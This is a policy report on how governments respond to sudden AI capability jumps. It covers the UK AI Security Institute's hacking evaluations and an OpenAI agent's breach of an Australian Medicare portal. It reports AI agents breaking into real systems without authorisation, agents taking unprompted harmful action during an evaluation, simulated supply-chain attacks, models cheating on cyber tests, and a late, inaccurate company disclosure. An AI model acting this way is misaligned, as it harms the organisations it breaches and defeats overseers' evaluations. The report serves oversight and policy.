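Thomas Birkland later made Kingdon's loose idea easier to test. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) quotes his definition of a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, causes or suggests harm to an identifiable place or community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time. The Mythos announcement fits most of this definition, but the flaws were in software used everywhere, not in one place or community. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) examined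 natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most such events change which issues dominate a policy field. Interest groups often try to widen or contain the issue. After a jump in AI capability, these groups will include companies selling models and campaigners who have wanted a particular law for years.

A policy can pass in this way without much thought about the event. DeLeo and colleagues warn that a new law after a disaster does not prove that a government has learned anything, since many such laws only increase funding for existing programmes without any check on how well they work.

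DeLeo and colleagues argue that COVID-19 was not a classic focusing event, because experts had expected a pandemic and the harm built up over time. In such cases, policymakers usually respond to indicators, such as case counts, rather than to a single shock. AI progress involves both, because test results accumulate for months before one announcement makes the public notice them all at once.

Pressure can also narrow officials' thinking. In 1981 Staw, Sandelands and Dutton proposed that people, groups and organisations under threat take in less information and concentrate control in fewer hands, which pushes them towards the response they know best. According to Psych Safety's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, a summary of their paper, they did not think this was always harmful. A familiar response may be right when conditions change gradually, and the advice to patch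 faster in April 2026 was familiar and sensible. Rigidity makes matters worse when the change is radical and past experience no longer applies. For example, a privacy regulator facing its first powerful open-weight model may issue a data protection order that does not affect copies already downloaded.

The theory also predicts that group members will rally behind their leader and play down dissent if they blame an outside source for the threat and expect to prevail. If they blame their own failings or expect to lose, cohesion falls and dissent increases. A foreign company's announcement is an outside threat, so a confident cabinet may stop listening to a lone analyst who thinks that the jump is exaggerated or that everyone else has misunderstood it.

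The evidence for this theory is weaker than its popularity suggests. Staw and his colleagues only reviewed existing studies, and most of their evidence on individuals dates from the 1940s and 1950s. *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the research since then and found that scholars often apply the theory loosely and have not settled which threats produce rigidity or under what conditions. The remedies are easy enough to try anyway. *Reexamining threat rigidity* (2009) recommends borrowing from crew resource management, which trains airline crews to speak up when a captain may be wrong. A ministry could assign one official at its first meeting to argue that the event is smaller than it looks, or of a different kind.

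Officials who are short of facts also reason from cases they remember. In *Analogies at War*, Khong (1992) studied the American decisions on Vietnam in 1965, when leaders drew on Munich, the Korean War and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu. Khong argues that they used these comparisons to reach their decisions, not merely to justify them afterward, so a bad comparison can lead to a bad decision. An official who thinks of a new model as a computer virus will want to contain it, and may forget that defenders can use it. One who thinks of it as a large batch of security updates will want more engineers, and may forget that attackers can use it too. Even a good precedent can fail when one fact differs, as Italy's privacy regulator found when it tried the kind of order that had worked on OpenAI against DeepSeek.

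### Why governments underreact

Cairney and Zahariadis write that most policy windows close before anyone can use them. A single event is often not enough to open one. DeLeo and colleagues cite research in which windows opened only after experience of a problem had accumulated, sometimes in neighbouring jurisdictions. Boin and colleagues add that people disagree about whether a threat exists, and that even a threat they agree on has to compete with other urgent problems.

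Anton Leicht argues in *The Awareness Gap* that middle powers have a more basic problem, which is that their leaders underestimate how far and how fast AI is moving. As a result, they fail to make the difficult trades that would secure computing power and access. His main evidence is how they responded to the Biden administration's diffusion framework, which sorted countries into three tiers for buying advanced AI chips. The framework placed India in the second tier and split the EU between tiers, which threatened joint European projects. Yet Leicht saw no serious public response from the leaders of the affected governments. The exception was the United Arab Emirates, which had money for chips and energy to run them. It negotiated a deal that the framework would not have allowed, and the Trump administration then scrapped the framework.

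Public silence is imperfect evidence, since governments may have complained in private. But Leicht warned before the Mythos announcement that Washington might next control who could use American models over the internet, and in June 2026 it did. He was less accurate in expecting a gradual decline, with no single month's news alarming enough to make middle powers change course. Ministers were holding emergency meetings within days of the April announcement. It is less clear whether the announcement changed their long-term plans, and Leicht advises judging governments by what they build and buy instead of by the strategy units they announce.

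He also reports that visits from the heads of AI companies have made many European policymakers more sceptical, because they suspect a sales pitch. The suspicion is reasonable, but it may have led them to expect too little. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that nearly everyone had been too cautious. The public and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in prediction contests) underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

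Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies reached $100 billion in July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted a top score of 32% by the end of the year on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, but models reached 94% by September. Because these forecasts covered revenue and ability, they don't show that warnings of harm were right, but they do suggest that a ministry planning around the average expert forecast would have been late.

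### The ladder of options

A government's choices in the first days range roughly from waiting to legislating. Those closer to legislating generally need more legal authority and are harder to undo.

| Step | Who can usually authorise it | How easily a government can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | A minister, or nobody if officials simply drift | Easily at first; not at all once irreversible harm occurs |
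| Warn | A cyber agency, regulator or minister | Officials can correct a warning, but false alarms cost them credibility |
| Convene | A minister, regulator or national security office | Easily |
| Seek access | A ministry or AI security institute asks; the developer decides, sometimes with its own government | Easily on paper; harder once agencies rely on the model |
| Restrict | Ministries for official devices; a regulator or court with legal grounds for wider limits | An order can end quickly, but the supplier may not return |
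| Legislate | Parliament | Slowly, by amendment or repeal |

A government can send a warning, call a meeting and ask for access on the same morning, because none of these steps usually needs a new law. Moving from asking to compelling is the bigger step, because officials then need legal grounds, and someone outside government bears much of the harm if they are wrong.

Waiting is the easiest option to misuse, because ministers can later describe inaction as prudence. A minister who waits for a test result due on Thursday has made a decision and can revise it on Friday. Waiting without setting a date or asking for any information is just hoping. If officials issue warnings for every new model, people will stop paying attention, so officials should use each warning to tell people what to do and when the government will update it.

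Seeking access is the only step whose outcome a foreign company or government decides. It may also take weeks, as Japan and South Korea found, so there is little reason to wait for the facts to become clear before asking.

Governments can rarely pass legislation in the first week, although ministers can announce a bill in an afternoon. Schwab and colleagues report that Brazil's general AI bill has been before the legislature for more than three years. Chile's bill has been before its legislature since 2024, and two Chilean experts they consulted did not expect it to advance in its present form. In most countries, officials responding to a jump have to use existing law.

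### What the law allows

That law contains little about frontier models. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions and found 382 relevant provisions in 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills. Only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. Of the 136 that deal with testing a model or checking claims about it, six are binding. Ninety provide for self-assessment, in which the organisation checks its own work.

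Schwab and colleagues conclude that no jurisdiction outside the EU places a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. But their detailed count lists Article 30 of South Korea's AI Framework Act as a binding provision on evaluation that applies to developers, so South Korea is probably best treated as a partial exception. It is also the only jurisdiction in the sample to put binding obligations on providers of general-purpose models without inheriting them from the EU.

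Most of these rules also take effect too late to help with a jump. Of the 127 prohibitions in the study, 90 forbid a use of AI and 13 forbid a harmful outcome, so authorities have to wait for misuse or damage. The other 24 forbid a capability, but none of the 127 takes effect when a model reaches a set level of capability. Half the jurisdictions also have no duty of their own to report serious AI incidents, and none has a binding duty to report near misses. In most middle powers, a company could finish training a far more dangerous model without triggering any legal duty.

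The people who understand the models and the people with legal powers usually work in different organisations. Schwab and colleagues identify 31 public bodies created specifically for AI. Only four have enforcement powers, and one of those exists only in a Kenyan bill. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates models, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models that companies choose to submit and cannot order changes to them.

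Older regulators partly fill this gap. Financial regulators' guidance on AI is not law, yet Schwab and colleagues class 15 of its 21 provisions as enforceable in practice. The regulator already supervises the banks, and a bank that ignores the guidance can expect questions at the next inspection. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies there take ministry guidance to mean "obey". Regulators can apply this pressure quickly and without a new law. It works on the firms that use AI but not on the foreign company that made the model.

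Schwab and colleagues left out defence and national security law, much of which is unpublished, so governments may hold emergency powers that the 22% figure does not include. They recorded what the texts they reviewed require, up to 30 July 2026, but did not observe how officials apply them.

The EU has the strongest powers. Its AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to carry out adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model fail or misbehave. Providers must also report serious incidents to the AI Office. But the Act does not require an independent tester, and the only deadline it sets for these reports is "without undue delay". The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026), the Commission can evaluate models, restrict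 their access to the EU market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers came after the shocks of April and June, and would have given the EU little control over Mythos Preview because it was not on general sale. They would be more useful if a model on sale in Europe turned out to have weak safeguards. The Commission could then demand a fix and enforce that demand, while most other middle powers could only ask for one.

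### Acting now or waiting for a test

An example with invented numbers shows when delay makes sense. Suppose officials think there is a 30% chance that a new model poses a severe threat. Acting against a threat that turns out to be minor causes a loss of 10, in disruption and wasted money. Waiting causes a loss of 40 if the threat is severe. The government could also wait for a reliable test and act on the result, which cuts the loss from delay to 8.

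| Choice | Calculation | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 0.7 × 10 | 7 |
| Wait without a test | 0.3 × 40 | 12 |
| Wait for a reliable test, then act if necessary | 0.3 × 8 | 2.4 |

With these costs and no test, acting at once is better than waiting whenever the chance of a severe threat is above 20%, so the government should act even though the threat is probably not severe. If a test is available, waiting for its result saves 4.6 compared with acting at once, so the government should be willing to pay up to that much for it.

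The result depends on several assumptions. Each loss is measured against the best choice officials could have made with full knowledge, so acting against a severe threat counts as no loss. Prompt action prevents all the harm, and waiting does no harm if the threat is minor. The test is free and always right, and the government acts on it immediately.

Real tests make mistakes. If this one missed one in five severe threats and raised a false alarm over one in ten minor threats, the average loss from waiting for it would rise to about 5, which is still better than acting without its result. A slow test is a bigger problem. If the harm from a severe threat grew by 8 a week, waiting would stop being worthwhile after just under three weeks.

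The government can also take a small precaution while it waits for the reliable test, such as telling hospitals and power companies to patch their systems sooner. Suppose this warning causes a loss of 1 if the threat is minor, and reduces the loss from delay from 8 to 4. Warning now and waiting for the test would then lead to an average loss of 1.9, less than any choice in the table.

The 30% is the least reliable number, because on the first day it is largely a guess, and Todd's results suggest that outside forecasters tend to underestimate AI progress. Officials can at least check how wrong it would have to be to change the answer. The size of the worst case matters even more. If the worst-case loss from waiting without a test were 400 instead of 40, acting now would be better at any probability above about 2.4%.

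## How does independent expertise change the response?

A government can wait for test results before it responds only if someone can run the tests. In the first days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, officials heard very different accounts of it. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos Moment* describes how the Bank of England, the Treasury and other British authorities began urgent talks about the risk to banks, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun dismissed the reaction as "drama". Britain's AI Security Institute had early access to the model and published its findings on 13 April, six days after the announcement. Ministers could then check Anthropic's claims against the institute's results.

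### What the institute tested

The AI Security Institute used capture-the-flag challenges to test individual hacking skills. In each one, a model has to find a weakness in a small target system, exploit it and retrieve a hidden piece of data. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. The institute found that Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

A real attack chains dozens of steps across many machines, so the institute also built simulated networks, known as cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full control. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed on the other range, "Cooling Tower", which represents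 a site with industrial control systems. But it got stuck in the ordinary office IT, so the failure revealed little about its skill at attacking industrial equipment.

With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But the important finding for officials was that a model could complete such an attack at all, and one success was enough to establish that. The scores were also still rising when the model reached its limit of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, so an attacker willing to pay for more would probably do better.

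### Telling a step from a trend

A minister who saw only the 73% could not have known whether the previous model scored 70% or 20%. The AI Security Institute had tested frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, so it could supply the comparison. By spring 2026 it had tested more than 30 advanced models, according to the annual report of its parent ministry, DSIT. The institute gives successive models the same tasks and token limits, so a change in the score should reflect a change in the model.

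In April the institute used this record to give a mixed answer. It described the capture-the-flag results as continued improvement, in line with a steady rise over two years. It saw a significant improvement only on the ranges, which no earlier model had finished.

By May the single-skill results looked less ordinary. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated models' "time horizons" on a set of self-contained hacking tasks. A time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes with a given probability. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at 80% reliability was 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute had estimated that time horizons were doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and then both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored well above even the faster trend.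 The institute's researchers could not tell whether the two models were a one-off or the start of a steeper trend.

The revision matters for planning. With a doubling time of eight months, the length of task a model can handle grows almost threefold in a year. With 4.7 months it grows nearly sixfold, and with the four months that ministers gave in their April letter, eightfold. The February figure does not depend on any one model, because leaving out any single result keeps it between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It is less certain for long tasks, because the institute had only six that take an expert eight hours or more.

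Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion from different data. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits, and placed Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend.

In the institute's May retest, the newer version of Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. The rise from three to six on "The Last Ones" could be partly luck, but the success on "Cooling Tower" is harder to attribute to luck. Because the gain came from a later version of the same model, a government that relies on a test result filed under the model's name may be using an outdated figure within weeks.

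### How the limits shaped the advice

The simulated networks had no active defenders and lacked security tools that many companies use. The model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and it started with access to the network. The institute therefore limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended company networks to which the model already had access.

It therefore advised organisations to install security updates, control who has access, configure systems securely and keep comprehensive logs. Ministers asked for much the same in their letter two days later. For example, a company that records activity on its network and has somebody watching has a defence that the model did not face in the tests.

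If the model had broken into networks with active defenders, a certificate for basic security would have been a poor response, and regulators might have had to consider taking some services offline. Japan's financial regulator, which relied on the British results, did ask banks to prepare for shutdowns. That was prudent for an authority that couldn't test for itself how serious the threat was.

### Why Britain had the model and others did not

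Britain's institute was the only body outside the United States with access to Mythos in early May, according to Digital Today's *South Korea's ICT ministry eyes access to Anthropic's Mythos*. Japan and South Korea did not have access, although each had its own institute.

Staff numbers explain part of the difference. The British institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to AISI. Japan's had roughly 30 people when the government drafted its AI plan in late 2025, The Legal Wire reports. A developer has more reason to hand over an unreleased model if the testers are likely to find something useful. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic said in September 2025 that it was giving government researchers models at several stages of development, along with internal security information. Anthropic changed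 its defences in response to what they found.

A signed agreement did much less. In October 2025 the Japan AI Safety Institute and Anthropic agreed to exchange information on evaluation methods, according to the institute's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025). Canada also had an agreement with Anthropic, but neither country had got into Project Glasswing by May. Kim Myung-joo, the head of South Korea's institute, told Digital Today that his country did not yet have even an agreement.

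Legal powers made no visible difference in April. The EU has the strongest, but CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* questions whether they applied to a model that Anthropic had not put on the European market. The law also exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* points out that, without technical details, European regulators had limited ability to assess the risk or decide which defences to prioritise. The British institute had those details even though it has no power to demand a model.

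Japan and South Korea gained access in June through other parts of government, not their institutes. Japan's finance minister arranged it with the US Treasury. Asia Business Daily's *MSIT and Anthropic Discuss 'Mythos' Issues* (2026) reports that South Korea's science ministry had put its AI safety institute at the centre of its bid, but Reuters' *South Korea secures access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model, Science Ministry says* names the internet security agency, KISA, as the body that joined. It was only in June that Japan published a draft plan expected to make its institute responsible for cyber evaluations of frontier models, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Japan Revises AI Basic Plan Six Months In* (2026).

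Being a US ally was not enough either, since Japan, South Korea and Canada are all allies. But events in September showed that American consent was necessary. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the British institute beforehand, the first time it had done this with one of its models, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute still had the staff and record of work with Anthropic that it had in April. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes a US official giving the reason as "because they're American companies". RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that an executive order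 in June had already provided for the US government to preview certain models before any other trusted partner.

Washington dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph story summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). That was 17 days after the Politico report but 40 days after Mythos 5.1 came out. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, had lobbied for the change. Stan (2026) reports in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that, when asked whether the change would last, Narayan said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

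Skilled staff and a developer's trust best explain why Britain had the model in April, but they were not enough to secure the next one once the US government objected.

### How experts in different countries influence governments

In 1992 the political scientist Peter Haas described "epistemic communities", networks of professionals with recognised expertise in a subject that matters for policy. Their members share values, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging evidence, and policy goals. Haas argued that they gain influence when politicians are uncertain, because officials who don't understand a problem turn to people who can explain it. If specialists in several capitals give the same explanation, their governments may respond alike with little negotiation. In earlier work on pollution in the Mediterranean, he had found that governments did most where such specialists had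 established themselves in the administration.

AI evaluators fit this description only in part. Their main body is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The UK government announced the new name and Britain's role as coordinator in December 2025, in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

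The members agree most on standards of evidence. According to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they think testers should decide what a test is for before running it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and state how uncertain the results are. They have not agreed on whether a test should start from a theory of how the measured ability would lead to harm, though Haas thought such a community shares causal beliefs of this kind. Their aims also differ. CAISI, the American member, wrote in February 2026 that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

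Members have also tested AI agents together, in an exercise published in July 2025. Agents are models that use tools and carry out tasks over many steps. Singapore's institute led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain's led the work on cybersecurity. The members cared more about learning how to test agents than about ranking the models. A year later the network completed its first guide to best practice, including how to choose benchmarks and get the best performance out of a model, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Such work makes it easier for Canada, for example, to rely on a French result without repeating the test.

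But the network has no mandate for a crisis. Its stated work is the science of measurement, and membership gave the other countries no useful warning of the American order in June 2026. Yoo (2026), in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*, reports that when members met in Seoul the following month, delegates asked for earlier access to US government information before Washington took such steps again. The weakness extends beyond this group. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries from public information and found that cross-border exchange of risk information and joint exercises were among the clearest gaps.

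The International AI Safety Report follows a slower timetable. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and Britain's institute coordinates it. The interim edition of May 2024 set out the evidence on AI progress and risks, and where researchers disagreed. Experts met in Seoul on 15 May 2026 to discuss that year's edition, according to KDI's *‘2026 International AI Safety Report’ Presentation and Discussion Event Held* (2026). South Korea was still working on its plan for Mythos at the time. Although ministers can't use a periodic review to judge how dangerous last week's model is, it can give advisers in many countries the same background before the next announcement. By Haas's argument, that makes a similar response more likely.

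### Goodwill, ageing tests and blind spots

The September dispute strengthened an old objection to the British model. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note that the institute relies on companies' goodwill and that only legislation could change this. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, who called any British AI strategy that relies on the institute beyond the next two years "unserious". The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex wants governments to require independent testing.

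A British law of that kind would help with models on sale in Britain but would do little about a model that an American company supplies only to Americans. A company under instructions from Washington might also keep its product out of Britain rather than hand it over for testing. The institute can do much of its work without permission. It assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, jointly with CAISI, and it can test closed models once they go on sale. Without early access, it loses the period before release, when a developer can most easily fix what the testers find.

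Testers who need a company's cooperation might also avoid embarrassing it, but there is little sign of this so far. On 28 September, during the dispute, the AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software or suppliers that the target trusts.

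Tests also go out of date quickly. By May, Mythos Preview was completing all six of the institute's longest self-contained tasks every time, so those tasks could no longer show how much better its successor was. The institute had to limit models to 2.5 million tokens per task to measure them at all, though it allows up to forty times as many on its ranges. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports the institute's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". Cheating can also inflate scores, and in July the institute found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations.

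The institute is building harder ranges with active defences, and it releases tools that help testers check what an agent did. A model that passes every task in an outdated test is still at least as capable as those tasks require. Knowing that minimum is often enough to support advice to patch faster, but it is less useful for deciding whether a new model is a bigger jump than the last one.

Blind spots are harder to guard against, partly because institutes that use the same methods can make the same mistakes. Several national institutes run their tests on Inspect, the British institute's free software. Results on software tasks from METR, an American non-profit, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months, close to the British institute's 4.7 months for cyber tasks. But both organisations judge models by how long the tasks would take a human, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

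The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a routine cyber evaluation in August 2026 in which AI agents took sustained, harmful action against real people and organisations without being told to. The evaluation was meant to measure what the models could do when told to attack, and it ran with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. An agent powered by Mythos 5 was responsible for most of the activity. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the incident was more severe than the institute had anticipated.

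The institute published this failure, then changed its security and analysed the model's behaviour. Publishing such failures gives outsiders a chance to correct them. Evidence from people who work differently probably offers better protection than evidence from another institute using the same software. South Korea's trial inside banks, for example, examined systems with real layers of defence, which the British ranges lacked.

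### What a small country could buy, borrow or share

Few countries could copy the British institute, which also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing power. CSIS, an American think tank cited by veda.ng, estimated that most institutes had budgets of around $10 million a year in October 2024. hey.paris' *AISI international comparison* reports that Australia has committed A$29.9 million to its own. Japan plans a larger institute with about 200 staff, according to JD Supra's *Post Election Japan*. A country with ten specialists is unlikely to receive unreleased models, and should probably not organise its team around getting them.

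The cheapest option is to borrow another institute's tools and findings. The British institute's Inspect software is free, and the institute released more of its software in June 2026 under the name Engineering Playbook. Its main findings on Mythos Preview were public within a week. Most governments would have benefited in April from having a few people who could read such results critically and explain them to a finance ministry the same day. Governments can also save money on the institution itself by using an existing one. Canada placed its institute's research programme at CIFAR, an established research organisation (Brooks, 2024, *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*).

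Sharing takes more negotiation. Australia's institute agreed in May 2026 to exchange research findings with Britain's. Germany and Britain issued a joint statement on AI safety and security the following month. Small countries could also divide the work, with one testing models in its own language and another concentrating on fraud. In advice published through the network, the French institute recommends that testers with limited resources first identify the decision a test will inform and what result would change it. It then recommends starting with a light test and going further only if they find something.

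Governments can also buy testing from private firms. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that Britain's accreditation service certify companies that meet official requirements, and foreign governments could hire from the same list. Governments would still need someone who can supervise the contractor. ITPro has linked incidents involving AI from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to misconfigurations at one testing firm, Irregular.

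A small team's own testing is most useful on systems that nobody abroad will examine, such as a national tax service or a regional hospital network. KISA needed only a commercially available model and the owner's consent to break into a South Korean company's website in ten minutes.

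## Who needs to be able to reach whom, and how fast?

Testing helps only with problems the testers know about. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website while looking for health statistics. Australia had an AI Safety Institute and a national cyber agency, and the body that ran the website had a 24-hour security centre. None of them learned of the break-in until September, after OpenAI emailed a public inbox.

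### The Medicare breach

OpenAI had asked an experimental model, which it did not intend to release, how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The model was supposed to use published figures but had trouble finding them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament, reports that the model tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to the portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. There it found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without an account or password.

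OpenAI did not notice the Medicare breach at first. In July, after its agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company reviewed billions of old training and evaluation runs. Its security team had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August. At 2.42 am on 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and found the message the following afternoon.

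They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency, the same day. They did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June*, 2026, relaying reporting by the Guardian). The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier that month and said Altman did not mention it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in New York on 23 September and complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026).

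The prime minister's office heard of the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the breach and another 29 to tell anyone in Australia. The Australian government then took nine days to pass the news to the prime minister's office.

OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Its report was inaccurate despite the delay. The email of 10 September said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes a later company statement that lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Anyone who relied on the email would have had less reason to change passwords.

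The email also called the matter a "security vulnerability", as an outside researcher would when reporting a flaw, although OpenAI's model had already used the flaw to run commands and copy internal files.

OpenAI's models had also accessed the websites of three other bodies. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company told the Victorian health department on 10 September, a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales on 18 September and the Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September. The known harm was small. OpenAI said its models took no individual patient or crime records, and Albanese said no personal information was believed to have been accessed, according to *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026). The portal held mostly statistics, so the outcome might have been worse if the agent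 had found the same kind of flaw in a system holding patients' files.

Australia then ordered departments to check the security of outdated computer systems (CNA, *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack*, 2026) and commissioned a review of its own conduct. That review, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, judged both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also criticised the government, because officials had tested procedures for malicious attacks but none for an incident like this, and nobody considered the wider policy questions early on.

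On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including one to consider requiring AI safety incidents to be reported within a time limit. Albanese went further that day, promising compulsory breach reporting, independent checks of frontier models and a new regulator, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). The government plans to legislate in 2027. Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting* adds that the law would require security controls during development as well as deployment. This matters because a law covering only products on sale would have missed an internal model.

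### Four links to arrange beforehand

The Australian case mainly involved the link between a government and a developer. A government also needs to reach the developer's home government, other middle powers, and its own infrastructure operators and public. The terms suggested below are based on what went wrong in Australia and on existing notification rules for other hazards.

| Link | Named contacts | Secure means | What to report | Time limit | Confidentiality |
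|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Duty officers at the company and the national cyber agency | Encrypted line, with a call back to confirm the sender | Unauthorised access by a model; test results before a restricted launch | 24 hours from first suspicion, then updates | Details of a flaw stay secret until someone fixes it |
| Developer's home government | Officials responsible for cyber defence and export controls | Diplomatic or intelligence line | Planned limits on access; dangerous test findings | Before an order takes effect, or within 24 hours after it | Classified if necessary, with a version that operators can read |
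| Other middle powers | Duty officers at cyber agencies | Existing networks between those agencies | Confirmed incidents and signs that others are affected | 24 hours from confirmation | A label stating who else may see the report |
| Operators and public | One executive at each operator; one government spokesperson | Direct calls and alerts; then a public statement | What to patch or switch off; which facts officials have confirmed | Operators the same day; public once disclosure is safe | No technical details that would help an attacker |

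Contacts between governments and developers work best if the people already know each other. PM&C recommends exploring secondments and staff exchanges with AI companies. It also wants Australia to gain leverage over these companies by attracting their research and safety work. Developers can reach many governments at once through an international body. Chatham House notes that Anthropic reportedly agreed in May to brief the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system.

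Communication with the developer's home government failed in June, when Washington left even Japan waiting for an explanation of its order against Anthropic. The US executive order on previewing models asks developers to give US agencies 30 days to test models before release, so those agencies could learn of a capability jump up to a month before release. An ally could ask in advance for a short summary of any result that affects its hospitals or power grid, which is a smaller request than asking for access to the model.

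Middle powers already have ways of warning each other. In June the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, issued joint advice on AI-driven attacks. Its main points include faster patching and fewer connections to the outside world, according to Cyber Daily. General advice like this can take weeks to agree, but a notice that an AI agent has broken into a government portal is more urgent, because other countries can then ask the agent's developer whether its review found break-ins in their systems too. The network of AI testing bodies could carry such notices if its members gave it the crisis role that Chatham House proposes.

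Operators are the easiest group for a government to reach, but only if it knows whom to call. Under Australian official guidance, *Defending against AI enabled cyber attacks*, large organisations should appoint a named executive who is accountable for these risks. Boards should also accept brief outages more often for urgent patching, so that the executive can act on a warning without first arguing about downtime. Services Australia had been told about its weaknesses. Information Age's *Govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident* reports that auditors from ANAO, the national audit office, had found its arrangements for cyber incidents only "partly effective". The auditors also recorded that 82% of the federal bodies surveyed said they had an incident response plan, but such a plan is little use if the first warning goes to an address it doesn't cover.

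### What existing notification rules require

Countries have written rules on sudden dangers before, usually after someone failed to give a warning.

| Rule | Who must tell whom | What starts the duty | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, 1986 | The state responsible tells affected states and the International Atomic Energy Agency | A radioactive release that may cross a border and matter for safety there | "Forthwith" |
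| International Health Regulations, 2005 | A state tells the World Health Organization (WHO) | An event that may be an international health emergency | 24 hours after assessing it |
| EU AI Act | The provider of a model with systemic risk tells the EU's AI Office | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" |

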